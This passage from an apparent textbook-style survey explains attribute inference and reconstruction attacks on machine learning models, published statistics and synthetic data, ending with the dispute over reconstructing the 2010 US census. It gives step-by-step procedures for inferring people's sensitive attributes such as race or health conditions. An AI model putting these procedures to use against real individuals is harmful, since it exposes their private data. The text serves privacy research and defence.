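The bell curve works for numerical predictions, such as doses or nights. A classifier predicts a category, so its errors have no size. In their 2015 paper *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried the attack on decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions and gives the same prediction for everyone who reaches the same endpoint.

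In this version, described in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, the attacker uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model outputs each label for people with each true label.

1. Enter the target's record with each possible value a, and note the predicted label y′.
2. Look up how often the model outputs y′ for people whose true label is y, the target's known label.
3. Multiply this rate by the prior probability of a, and name the value with the largest product.

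One of the test models predicted how happy someone's marriage was from their answers to the US General Social Survey. The sensitive attribute was whether the person had watched an X-rated film in the past year, and about 20% had said yes. Suppose the attacker knows that a woman is unhappily married, and the model predicts "unhappy" if the attacker enters yes for the films and "happy" if the attacker enters no. Suppose the error table shows that, for people in unhappy marriages, the model outputs "unhappy" 60% of the time and "happy" 40%. The attacker multiplies each rate by the prior for that answer, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for yes and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for no. The attacker therefore guesses no, even though only yes makes the model's prediction correct. The attacker would guess yes only if its rate in the error table were more than four times the rate for no.

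The attack therefore guesses the common value for almost everybody. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues ran it against a neural network trained on 15,235 survey records. It named six people as having watched pornographic films and was right about one. Fredrikson and colleagues reported that, on a decision tree, it wrongly concluded that someone had watched pornography almost 60% of the time. This presumably means almost 60% of the people it named, since it names so few.

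Fredrikson and colleagues' improved attack needs white-box access. BigML, a company that hosts models online, published its trees with the number of training records that had followed each path. A target known to be in the training data must have followed one of these paths. If entering yes for the sensitive question leads to a path that many training records took and entering no leads to a rare one, that is evidence for yes. Using the counts, they inferred sensitive answers on two trees with no false positives among people in the training data, though this doesn't show how many people with the sensitive answer the attack missed. Its precision was much worse for people outside the training data.

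### Asking which completed record was in the data

Yeom and colleagues also turned membership inference into an attribute attack that works with any membership test. The attacker fills in the missing attribute with each possible value. If the model overfits, the record with the true value should look most like a training record.

1. Make one copy of the target's record for each possible value of the attribute.
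2. Run the membership test on every copy.
3. Keep the values whose copies pass as training records.
4. If several pass, name the one that is most common in the population. If none passes, give no answer.

A simpler variant picks one value at random, tests only the copy with that value, and guesses the value if the copy passes. Yeom and colleagues proved that this variant's member gap equals the membership test's gap divided by the number of possible values. The variant does not use the relationship between the sensitive attribute and the known ones.

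Yeom and colleagues were surprised to find that testing every copy produced a larger member gap on the warfarin data than the direct attack from 2014. The diabetes example suggests how this can happen. With errors of one night for members and two for outsiders, the best membership test accepts a record if the forecast is within 1.36 nights of the actual stay. For τ = 2, the three attacks compare as follows.

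| Attack | Right, in the data | Right, outside the data | Member gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the value with the closer forecast | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| Test one random copy | 41.3% | 25.2% | 16.1 |
| Test every copy | 73.9% | 44.0% | 29.9 |

Testing every copy gives twice the member gap of the direct attack, but it is right less often about both members and outsiders. It gives no answer for about 30% of outsiders and 9% of members, and the game counts a missing answer as wrong. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular patient has diabetes would do better with the direct attack. Testing every copy is more useful for showing that a model behaves differently on its training records.

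### Confidence scores and labels

The error-table attack rarely guessed the less common value because the prior outweighed the model's output. Mehnaz and colleagues dropped both the prior and the error table. They reasoned that a model is more likely to be correct, and more confident, when it receives a training record with the true value. The attacker enters the target's record once with each possible value, compares the predicted labels with the true label, and follows one of three rules.

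- If exactly one value gives the correct label, name that value.
- If several values give the correct label, name the one for which the model is most confident.
- If no value gives the correct label, name the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

Suppose a man is happily married. If the model predicts "happy" with 70% confidence when the attacker enters yes for the films and 85% when the attacker enters no, the attacker guesses no. If the model wrongly predicts "unhappy" both times, with 60% confidence for yes and 75% for no, the attacker guesses yes.

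Some operators round their models' confidence scores or add noise to them as a defence, so Mehnaz and colleagues designed a second attack that needs only the predicted labels.

1. Query the model about many training records whose true labels are known, trying each value of the sensitive attribute.
2. Collect the records for which exactly one value gives the correct label, and assume that this value is the true one.
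3. Train a new classifier on these records to predict the sensitive attribute from the other attributes and the label.
4. Apply the classifier to any target, including people for whom the original queries were inconclusive.

This attacker does not use confidence scores but needs a great deal of other information. Mehnaz and colleagues assume the attacker knows the true label of every training record. The finished classifier relies mostly on the label, so it can handle missing attributes without further queries.

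The second step produces many errors. The table shows results for the marriage survey and for a US census dataset, where the model predicts income and the attacker guesses whether someone is married.

| Training data and model | Training records | Records with exactly one matching value | Matching value was the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, decision tree | 15,235 | 2,387 | 65% |
| Survey, neural network | 15,235 | 1,011 | 56% |
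| Census, decision tree | 35,222 | 9,263 | 78% |
| Census, neural network | 35,222 | 9,960 | 75% |

In the census data, where 52% of people were single, the matching value was a useful clue. In the survey, always guessing no was right for 80% of people overall, although that share may differ among the records with one matching value. Mehnaz and colleagues consider their attacks a success because they found many more of the people who had said yes than the older attack did. But neither attack did significantly better than random guessing against the survey's neural network.

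They also removed a column from the census data that listed whether a person was a husband or a wife, because it would have revealed their marital status without any model.

They explain that the attacks work because the model has trained on the target's record. But a model that hasn't memorised anyone can also be more accurate when it receives true values, because true values follow the patterns of the population. The classifier in the label-only attack also predicts one attribute from others, much as imputation does, except that it gets its training labels from the model. Finding out whether either attack reveals more than imputation requires a direct comparison, which Jayaraman and Evans later made.

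### Reading the neurons

The attacks on neural networks described so far use only the model's final output. Jayaraman and Evans added a white-box attack that uses the values inside the network. A neural network passes each record through layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Some of these numbers may correlate more strongly with the sensitive attribute than the final prediction does, because the last layer keeps only the information used to predict the label.

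1. Take a sample of records for which the sensitive attribute is known, run them through the network, and note the output of each neuron.
2. Find the neurons whose outputs correlate most strongly with the sensitive value.
3. Run the targets' records through the network and score each person by the outputs of those neurons.
4. Name the people with the highest scores.

The attack ranks people by score, which suits finding people with a rare condition better than a yes-or-no guess for everyone. The attacker needs the network's weights and a sample with known sensitive values. The attacker could also use that sample to train an ordinary classifier that predicts the attribute without the network, so a fair baseline has to include such a classifier. A high score may reflect a pattern in the population rather than anything the network retained about the person's own record.

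## Guessing an attribute from published statistics and synthetic data

Suppose the hospital also publishes tables about its knee patients. One table shows 41 patients with diabetes last year, and another shows 40 among those under 80. A neighbour who knows that only one patient was 80 or older can subtract 40 from 41 and conclude that this patient has diabetes. If the baseline is 85%, the two tables raise the neighbour's success rate to 100%.

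Many organisations hide counts below a minimum, such as 5, so that no table describes a very small group. That rule doesn't help here because both counts are far above the minimum. It also fails if the hospital updates its total every week and the neighbour knows that only one patient arrived between two updates.

Rounding works better, because rounding to the nearest 5 turns both counts into 40 and the difference disappears. But an attacker can combine many slightly inaccurate counts, and the errors then have to be surprisingly large to protect anyone.

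### How much error protects a column

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) works out how large the error in published statistics must be to protect privacy. It reduces the data to a single column of n bits, one per person, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The attacker names any group of people and receives the number of 1s in the group, plus or minus some error. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so the baseline is 50%.

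In a small example, a firm has four employees, with Ana and Bo in sales and Cleo and Dan in IT. The firm publishes exact counts of employees with a certain condition.

| Group | Members | Number with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Ana, Bo | 1 |
| IT | Cleo, Dan | 1 |
| Women | Ana, Cleo | 1 |
| Men | Bo, Dan | 1 |

There are 16 ways to assign the condition to four people, and only two fit the table. Either Ana and Dan have it, or Bo and Cleo do. The attacker has ruled out the other 14, but the best guess about any one employee is still right only half the time, which is no better than the baseline.

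Now the firm adds that exactly one of its employees under 40 has the condition, and everyone except Dan is under 40. The total is two, so Dan must be the other. That means Cleo doesn't have it, so Ana does and Bo doesn't. This one extra count raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 100% for each of the four people.

Suppose instead that each published number is equally likely to be correct, one too high or one too low. The first four counts now rule out nothing, because the true count in a group of two is always within one of a published count of 1. The fifth rules out only the two assignments in which Ana, Bo and Cleo all have the condition. Ana doesn't have it in 8 of the 14 that remain, so the best guess about her is "no", with a 57% chance of being right. A guess about Dan still has a 50% chance of being right.

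An error of one is large in a firm of four, but in a larger dataset it protects a much smaller share of the people. Dinur and Nissim gave a short attack, with a short proof, showing that if the attacker gets an answer for every possible group and no answer is off by more than E, the attacker can recover all but 4E of the bits.

1. The attacker lists every possible column of n bits and discards any that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true column always survives.
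2. Take any other survivor and consider the people it wrongly marks as 0. Their true count is the size of this group, while the surviving column puts it at zero.
3. The published answer for this group is within E of both numbers, so the group has at most 2E members.
4. By the same reasoning, the survivor wrongly marks at most 2E people as 1. It is therefore wrong about at most 4E people.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 bits right, compared with about 500 by guessing.

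Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, so Dinur and Nissim's main result concerns an attack that runs in reasonable time. It needs on the order of n log n random groups and succeeds if the errors are much smaller than √n.

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a candidate column is wrong about 100 people, half of them in each direction. A random group contains about half of these people, and although the wrong 1s partly offset the wrong 0s, the candidate's count for the group typically differs from the true count by about √100 / 2 = 5. If the published errors are much smaller than that, many random groups will show that the candidate is wrong. More generally, a column that is wrong about a sizeable share of n people gives counts that are off by something like √n, and thousands of random groups will almost certainly rule it out. To avoid testing columns one at a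 time, the attacker lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for solving problems with linear constraints) to find values that fit the published answers, and rounds them to 0 or 1.

For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the total. If the 10,000 are a random sample from a larger population, chance alone can give a count a standard deviation of up to 50, so errors of this order needn't ruin the statistics. They don't guarantee privacy either, because among a million people, where √n is 1,000, someone with answers for every group could recover 99% of the column despite errors of up to 2,500.

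### Using the columns the attacker knows

Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses the members of each group by name, but a published table gives counts for groups defined by their characteristics, such as women in sales. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) showed that reconstruction still works if the attacker knows everyone's other columns. The attacker can then work out who belongs to each group, as in the example of the four employees, and turn each count into an equation.

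Let s be the sensitive column. The attacker builds a matrix A with one row for each of the m published counts and one column for each person. An entry is 1 if the person belongs to that group and 0 if not. The published numbers are then

z = As + e,

where e contains the errors. The attacker finds the column that fits z with the smallest total squared error, and rounds each entry to 0 or 1. If no published number is off by more than β, then

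number of people guessed wrongly ≤ 4mβ² / σ².

Here σ is the smallest singular value of A. If the sensitive column changes by a vector x, the counts change by a vector at least σ times as long as x. With the firm's first four counts, σ is zero, because moving the condition from Ana and Dan to Bo and Cleo leaves every count the same. The fifth count makes σ positive.

The proof is short. The m errors form a vector of length at most β√m, so the fitted column is at most β√m / σ away from the true one. Rounding gives a wrong bit only if the fitted entry is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the squared distance. The squared distance is at most mβ² / σ², so at most 4mβ² / σ² bits can be wrong.

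When the groups are random and there are many more counts than people, σ² is roughly m/4 and the bound becomes 16β². In a dataset of 10,000 people with errors of up to 5, the attacker would guess wrongly for at most 400 people, or 4%. With errors of up to 25, a quarter of √n, the bound reaches 10,000, which is the whole dataset, so it no longer limits the number of wrong guesses.

The number of counts grows quickly as the data holder combines columns. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues consider an organisation that publishes a count for the sensitive attribute combined with every set of k known yes-or-no columns. The attack needs somewhat more of these sets than there are people. With 10,000 people and pairs of columns, over 100 columns would be enough, leaving constants aside. Their proof assumes that the known columns are random and independent. Real columns are correlated, as age and retirement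 are, so some counts add little information to others and σ may be smaller.

An attacker can also turn published regression results into linear equations in the sensitive bits. This works because the coefficients of a fitted linear or logistic regression make a certain sum over everyone in the data equal zero, and each person's term in that sum can take only two values, depending on their bit. A variant of the attack that minimises absolute instead of squared errors works for counts even if a small fraction of them are wildly wrong.

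### When there are fewer statistics than people

An exact count for a large group reveals little about each member. Suppose again that the bits are uniform, and the attacker has one count for a group that includes the target. The best guess is whichever value most of the group has. Averaged over the possible counts, its chance of being right is

| People in the group | Chance of guessing a member's bit |
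|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

For larger groups this average is close to 1/2 + 0.4/√k, where k is the size of the group. But a count of zero or k reveals everyone's bit, however large the group is.

The 2003 result implies that substantial noise is unavoidable unless the number of answers grows more slowly than the number of people. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim concluded that a data holder can more realistically keep to such a limit as databases get larger. The limit isn't enough if the answers are exact, though, since the neighbour needed only two exact answers.

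Whether a short list of exact statistics reveals someone's secret attribute therefore depends on which statistics are on the list. In *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye built an attack called DeSIA to check this for one person at a time. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everyone's other attributes, so theirs knows only the target's. The attacker also knows the size of the dataset and that nobody else in it shares the target's combination of known attributes, and has records of other people from a similar population.

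The deterministic part of DeSIA tests whether the published numbers force an answer.

1. Treat the number of people with each possible combination of attributes as an unknown whole number, and write each published count as an equation.
2. Add an equation stating that exactly one person has the target's known attributes.
3. Use a solver to find any dataset that satisfies all the equations, and note the target's sensitive value in it.
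4. Forbid that value and run the solver again. If no solution exists, the value was the only one possible.

If a table shows no Hispanic men aged 70 to 74, for example, the solver will find no dataset in which a 72-year-old male target is Hispanic. It can also detect chains of subtractions that a person reading the tables would miss.

If both values are possible, the stochastic part estimates which is more likely. The attacker creates 20,000 imaginary datasets, each containing the target and a random selection of the other people the attacker has records for. Everyone in them, including the target, gets a random sensitive value. For each dataset, the attacker calculates the same statistics that were published, then trains a simple classifier to predict the target's value from them. The attacker then runs the classifier on the real statistics to guess the target's actual value.

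Mao and colleagues tested DeSIA on individual records that the US Census Bureau released to demonstrate its privacy methods. They took ten unusually large census blocks, treated a tenth of each block's residents as the confidential dataset and gave the rest to the attacker. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and race, and had to guess whether they were Hispanic. The researchers replaced the real values of that attribute with coin tosses, which put the baseline at 50%. The published statistics were a random selection of counts from 15 census tables, about one count for every four people.

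For comparison, they adapted two earlier attacks that try to reconstruct the entire dataset. The Census Bureau developed one and used it on the 2010 census. The other, by Travis Dick and colleagues, fits a synthetic dataset to the tables. Each produced 100 possible datasets, and the attacker took a majority vote among the records that most resembled the target's. The table gives each attack's AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the chance that the attack rates a random Hispanic resident as more likely to be Hispanic than a random non-Hispanic one.

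| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| DeSIA | 0.75 |
| DeSIA, without real records of other people | 0.72 |
| Dick and colleagues, with records of other people | 0.64 |
| Census Bureau, with or without such records | 0.63 |
| Dick and colleagues, without such records | 0.59 |

In the second row, the attacker replaced the other people's records with synthetic ones generated from the published counts alone.

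An average of 0.75 hides large differences between residents. At a threshold where DeSIA wrongly labelled one in 1,000 non-Hispanic residents as Hispanic, it correctly identified 14% of the Hispanic residents. With equal numbers of each, that is a precision of about 99%. The earlier attacks identified almost nobody at that threshold. For some of DeSIA's targets, the counts allowed only one possible value. Without those targets, its AUC was 0.67, and it still identified 6% of the remaining Hispanic residents at the same threshold.

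Mao and colleagues also released whole tables one after another. The table of residents by sex and age gave an AUC of 0.52, which is not significantly better than chance. Adding the same table for just Hispanic residents, the first to count the sensitive attribute, raised the AUC to 0.64, and a third table, for white non-Hispanic residents, raised it to 0.69. They conclude that a single table leaks little, but the first table could hardly have leaked anything in this test, because it doesn't include Hispanic origin and the coin tosses had removed any connection between origin and age.

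Replacing the recorded values with coin tosses also removed what an attacker could have guessed without any tables. When Mao and colleagues kept the recorded values, a classifier trained on the other residents reached an AUC of 0.998 without using any published counts, so these tables could add almost nothing for an attacker who has such records.

Random noise, even at fairly high levels, weakened DeSIA but didn't stop it. Noise disrupted the Census Bureau's attack more, because noisy counts can contradict one another and leave the solver with no dataset that fits them all.

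### Turning synthetic records back into counts

Anyone can compute a table of counts from a synthetic dataset. If the data is useful for research, the counts will be close to those in the real data. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher use this to apply linear reconstruction to synthetic records in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*.

Their attacker doesn't know which method generated the synthetic records, but knows every column of everyone's record except the sensitive one. They defend this strong assumption by noting that organisations sometimes release the same data twice. The US Survey of Income and Program Participation, for example, is available both as individual survey records and as synthetic records that also draw on tax data.

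The attack has four steps.

1. Choose two known characteristics, such as being a smoker and being over 60, and find the share of synthetic people with both who also have the sensitive attribute.
2. Multiply this share by the number of real people with both characteristics, which the attacker knows. If 30% of the synthetic smokers over 60 have diabetes and there are 20 such people in the real data, about six of them should have it.
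3. Repeat this for thousands of combinations.
4. Use linear programming to give every real person a value between 0 and 1 so that the total error across all the estimated counts is as small as possible. Round the target's value to get the guess.

The second step improves on reading the count directly from the synthetic data because it corrects for having too many or too few synthetic smokers over 60. The correction raised the attack's accuracy by up to 11 points against one generator.

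Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on samples of 1,000 records from two datasets. In the census data, the attacker guessed a person's sex. In the other dataset, which lists calls to the San Francisco fire department, the attacker guessed whether the unit that responded could give advanced life support. In both, the referee set the target's value by a coin toss, which again made the baseline 50%.

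They compared five ways of generating synthetic data, each producing a million records. The table's third column shows how far, on average, counts based on three columns of the data were from the real counts, excluding real counts of 10 or less. Where two figures appear, the first is for the census data and the second for the fire data.

| Generator | How it produces records | Average error of counts | Accuracy of the attack |
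|---|---|---|---|
| NonPrivate | Copies real records at random | under 1%; 1% | Well above 50% |
| BayNet | Draws each column according to its relationship with a few others | 4%; 33% | Well above 50% |
| RAP | Adjusts the records until their three-column counts match the real ones | 1%; 1% | 87.4%; 94.8% |
| CTGAN | Trains one neural network to produce records that another can't tell from real ones | 66%; 70% | About 50% |
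| IndHist | Draws every column separately | 108%; 95% | About 50% |

RAP is especially vulnerable because it is designed to preserve the counts that the attack uses. CTGAN and IndHist resisted the attack, but their counts were too inaccurate to be of much use for most research. Without differential privacy, no generator kept both its average error below 20% and the accuracy of the best of three attacks below 60%. BayNet came closest, with an attack accuracy of 60.8% on the census data.

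The comparison also included two older attacks. One finds the synthetic record closest to the target's, and the other trains a classifier on the synthetic data. Against RAP with a million synthetic records, linear reconstruction was more accurate than either, by 9.6 points on the census data and 4.8 on the fire data. With only 1,000 or 10,000 records, an older attack could do better.

The number of synthetic records matters because a small sample gives noisy counts. The next table shows the accuracy of linear reconstruction against RAP. For comparison, the last column gives the typical sampling error when the attacker estimates the size of a group of 100 among the 1,000 real people directly from the synthetic data.

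| Synthetic records | Accuracy, census data | Accuracy, fire data | Typical sampling error (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% | 0.3 |

For 1,000 people, √n is about 32. With 100 synthetic records, the sampling error alone is about that large, and the attack is barely more accurate than a coin toss. A data holder who tests a small synthetic dataset and then publishes a large one from the same generator would therefore underestimate the risk.

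The attack also needs enough counts. Combining the sensitive attribute with one known characteristic at a time gave only about 100 counts for 1,000 people, and the attack failed. Using two characteristics gave about 5,000 counts, and the attack succeeded against RAP and BayNet. Adding a third gave more than 100,000 counts, but these covered smaller groups and were less accurate, so the attack did slightly worse.

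Annamalai and colleagues also tested differentially private versions of RAP and BayNet. With private RAP at ε = 10, the attack's accuracy on the census data fell by 38.4 points to 49%, no better than a coin toss, even though the same ε gives a single survey answer practically no protection. Private BayNet did not clearly improve the balance between accuracy and protection. Private RAP did at ε = 100, but only for the census data.

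## Estimating the baseline, and the dispute over the 2010 US census

In the hospital examples, the share of patients with each condition was given. In practice, nobody knows exactly how likely diabetes is for a 52-year-old non-smoker of a certain weight, so an evaluator has to estimate the baseline from data.

A poor estimate of the baseline can make a harmless release look like a leak. Francis and Wagner describe a dataset of people's occupations. An attacker who knows that someone is a construction worker guesses that the person is a man, and is right 98% of the time. If the evaluator takes the baseline from the sex ratio in the whole dataset, it is 50%, and the attack appears to gain 48 percentage points. But 98% of construction workers are men, so anyone could have made the same guess without the data, and the gain over the correct baseline of 98% is zero.

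A guesser with no information about the target's record can do no better than the best possible guess, except by luck. Most estimates of the baseline are therefore too low, and when two disagree, the higher one is usually closer to the truth.

### Five ways to estimate the baseline

Suppose the data holder protects the occupation data by replacing the sex in a fifth of the rows with that of a random person. Five methods would give these baselines for guessing a construction worker's sex:

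| Method | Estimated baseline |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common value in the whole dataset | 50% |
| Train a predictor on separate data | Up to 98% |
| Run the attack on people outside the data | 87% for the attack described below |
| Train a predictor on the original data without the target | 98% |
| Give the target a random sex before making the release | 50%, by design |

The warfarin study used guessing the most common value as its baseline, which ignores everything the attacker knows about the target. This makes the baseline too low, but that does no harm if the release passes the test anyway. Francis and Wagner make this point about a study by Mark Elliot, who used the same kind of baseline for synthetic survey data and still found the data safe.

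A predictor trained on separate data can estimate the unknown attribute from the target's known ones, which is the imputation Jayaraman and Evans proposed as a comparison. The evaluator needs records from the same population that were not used in the release, and these may be hard to find. If the sample is small, old or from another region, the predictor will miss some patterns and the baseline will again be too low.

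In the third method, the evaluator runs the attack itself on a second release made without the target's record, or on a group of people kept out of the data from the start. This assumes no knowledge that attackers lack, since they will have a release to work from. But the release may be distorted, and an attack designed to exploit people's own records may be bad at guessing about anyone else. In the occupation data, random replacement leaves about 88% of the construction workers listed as men. An attack that copies the sex from one randomly chosen construction worker's row would be right for only 87% of construction workers outside the data, while always guessing "man" would be right for 98%.

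Francis and Wagner therefore train a predictor on the original data after removing the target. The evaluator can choose whichever predictor works best and doesn't need to make a second release. To save time, their software removes up to 1,000 people at once, trains one model on the rest and guesses the unknown attribute for everyone it removed. They say the baseline is meant to show how much anyone could work out about a person from other people's records, which they regard as no loss of privacy. They don't intend it to describe a real attacker, who wouldn't have the original data.

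This method can overestimate the baseline if people's records depend on each other. If a couple share a bank account and the evaluator removes only one partner's record, the predictor can copy the answer from the other's. Francis and Wagner simulated an extreme case by putting copies of each removed record back into the training data, and the baseline rose considerably. Settings that stop the predictor from overfitting largely solved the problem when there were one or two copies, but they also lowered the baseline by about 10% when there were none.

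The last method, the coin toss that Annamalai and colleagues used, requires no estimate of the baseline. They chose it to avoid an ambiguity in an earlier test by Stadler and colleagues, where the attacker could guess the attribute precisely even for people who weren't in the data.

The result, however, concerns an artificial attribute. After the coin toss only half of the targeted construction workers are men, and an attack may do much better than the baseline on them but no better on real construction workers. Mao and colleagues found the same contrast between random and recorded values in their census tables. A coin toss can also create unusual records, such as a woman in a job that few women do, and these may be easier to attack.

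### When an attack is sure about only a few people

Accuracy can mislead even when the attribute isn't rare. Suppose the baseline is 50%, and an attack on 1,000 people infers the attribute with certainty for 20 of them and does no better than a coin toss for the rest. On average, it is correct for 20 + 490 = 510 people, or 51%. That is only one percentage point above the baseline, yet the attack has fully exposed the attribute for 20 people, and the attacker may know which 20.

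Real attacks can be like this. Francis and Wagner mention a 2008 attack on Netflix ratings that re-identified only 2 of 50 targets with very high confidence, and an attack on data from the online course provider edX that did so for 3 of 135.

Their measure lets the attacker abstain. Each guess comes with a confidence score, and only guesses above a threshold count. Precision P is the share of counted guesses that are right. Recall R is the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a counted guess. (Elsewhere, recall usually means the share of positive cases that a method finds.) A higher threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision.

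To compare a precise attack on a few people with a less precise one on many, they combine the two numbers into a score:

score = P · [1 − (log R / log Rₘᵢₙ)^α] if R > Rₘᵢₙ, and score = R otherwise.

They suggest α = 3 and Rₘᵢₙ = 0.01%, or one person in 10,000. Precision then counts almost fully until recall becomes very low.

| Recall | Factor that multiplies precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
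| 1% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 |

The evaluator tries several thresholds for the attack and for the baseline predictor, takes the best score of each, and calculates

anonymity loss = (attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

This has the same form as Guo and colleagues' rescaled gain, with scores in place of success rates. Francis and Wagner consider a release safe against the attack if the loss is below 0.5, at risk between 0.5 and 0.75, and seriously exposed above that. For the attack on 1,000 people, accuracy alone would give a loss of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If the attacker guesses only for the 20 people, precision is 100% and recall is 2%, which gives a score of 0.92 and a loss of about 0.85.

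They tested the measure on nine datasets, which they protected by swapping values between rows. Their attack finds the rows most similar to the target's known attributes and guesses the most common sensitive value among them. Its confidence is higher when the match is close and the matching rows have the same sensitive value. They ran the attack 8,883 times on each version of the data, with different combinations of known and unknown attributes. They then compared their measure with the earlier method, which runs the same attack on people outside the data and never abstains.

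With 80% of the values swapped, both measures rated every attack as safe. With 20% swapped, the new measure flagged 2,264 attacks that the earlier one had rated safe, or 25.5% of the total, and put 110 of them in the serious category. In 1.5% of cases, the earlier measure flagged an attack that the new one rated safe. Most of the difference came from allowing abstentions. A version that kept the new baseline but required a guess for every target missed 17% of all attacks that the full measure flagged.

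These figures show how often the two methods disagree. The earlier method was wrong in those cases only if the new thresholds are right, and Francis and Wagner chose them by judgement. They know of no malicious attacks on anonymised data that could have guided the choice. Their settings also allow severe harm to a very small share of people. If an attacker can guess for only one person in 1,000, which is 300,000 people in a country of 300 million, a rise in precision from 10% to 92% is still about the limit of what they call safe, because they expect few attackers to bother.

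### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

Both problems, a missing baseline and a misleading average, arose in a long dispute over the US census. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which covered 309 million people. Many were counts for single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and some blocks had only one resident. Before computing the statistics, the Bureau swapped some households with similar ones nearby. It considered the resulting tables safe, although its rules prohibited publishing the individual records behind them.

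The Bureau later attacked its own tables in two stages.

1. It wrote 6.2 billion of the published statistics as equations and had a solver find a set of records that fitted them. Each record had a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).
2. It matched these records by block, sex and age with commercial data that included names and addresses, and read off each named person's race and ethnicity.

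The second stage is an attribute inference attack. The attacker knows the target's address, sex and age, and tries to infer which of 126 combinations of race and ethnicity applies to them.

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, discussed the plans for the 2020 census in a July 2018 talk, *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*. That year the Bureau decided, on the basis of the first stage alone, to protect the census with differential privacy. It gave detailed results in 2021, when Alabama sued over the decision. In a court declaration, Abowd reported that 46% of the reconstructed records matched someone on the same block in every respect, and that the attack had correctly re-identified 17% of the population.

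Abowd and Hawes (2022) point out in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that attackers could have bought better commercial data in 2010 than the Bureau used. The Bureau therefore also simulated a worst case, in which the attacker's information came from the census records themselves. According to the blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), this produced 238 million matches, of which about 180 million, or 58% of the population, were correct. Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

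### What guessing alone could achieve

The Bureau hadn't compared these rates with any baseline, so Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) tried to supply one in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks of realistic sizes with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random in national proportions. Then they drew more random combinations of age and sex and checked whether each matched anyone on the block. They found a match 52.6% of the time, largely because many people live on big blocks. On a block of 250 people, about the average for a US resident, the figure is 76%.

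For race and ethnicity, they assumed that everyone belonged to the largest group on the block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that most of the Bureau's matches would have occurred by chance.

Their guesser uses the national mix of ages and sexes, the size of each block and its largest racial or ethnic group. But they tested only whether a random record matches somebody on the block. If a block has one 40-year-old woman, ten random records of 40-year-old women would all count as matches. The Bureau's researchers later criticised this and allowed each real person to match only one record.

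The 46% also understated what the tables revealed. Most block tables give ages in groups, often of five years, so the solver had to pick many of the exact ages arbitrarily. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves wrote that one set of tables could easily be rearranged into a nearly perfect list of each block's residents by age group. In the Bureau's later analysis, 47% of reconstructed records matched a real person on exact age and the other attributes, but 92% matched when age group replaced exact age. Random guessing also did much worse on small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, it got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% of records on all attributes.

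In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) chose a baseline closer to the attribute inference game. His rule is to guess that a person belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. He applied it to a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with the new method for 2020, and checked the guesses against the original published tables.

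| | Bureau's attack, worst case | Francis's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Address, age and sex | Address |
| Share of people guessed | 85% | 98% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |

The rule was nearly 100% precise for 11% of people, since many blocks contain only one group. The Bureau's attack did no better than this baseline on average, and Francis saw "no compelling evidence" that the new protection was necessary. He didn't rule out that other attacks on the old tables might work better.

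Francis assumed that anyone may know the make-up of a block. The published counts include the target, which matters little in a large group. He didn't count the rule's correct guesses in blocks where the largest group had fewer than five members. But the rule is wrong about everyone outside their block's largest group, which the 75% average doesn't show.

Two other objections concerned what an attacker could know. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and would assign different identities to the records. Ruggles wrote in reply to a critic that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

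### People outside their block's majority

The Bureau's team responded with a revised analysis, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2025. To address Muralidhar's objection, they calculated how much any two reconstructions of a block could differ, with ages in 38 groups. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables. An attacker can do the same calculation with published data to find out which blocks have only one possible reconstruction.

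One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 Black and 4 white. Only one man was aged 67 to 69, and the tables show that he was white. Anyone who knew his address and age could look up his race.

The Bureau swapped households before making the tables, so a reconstructed record may belong to someone from another block. But the swapped file matched the original answers for 96% of people, and for 74% of those on blocks with fewer than ten residents.

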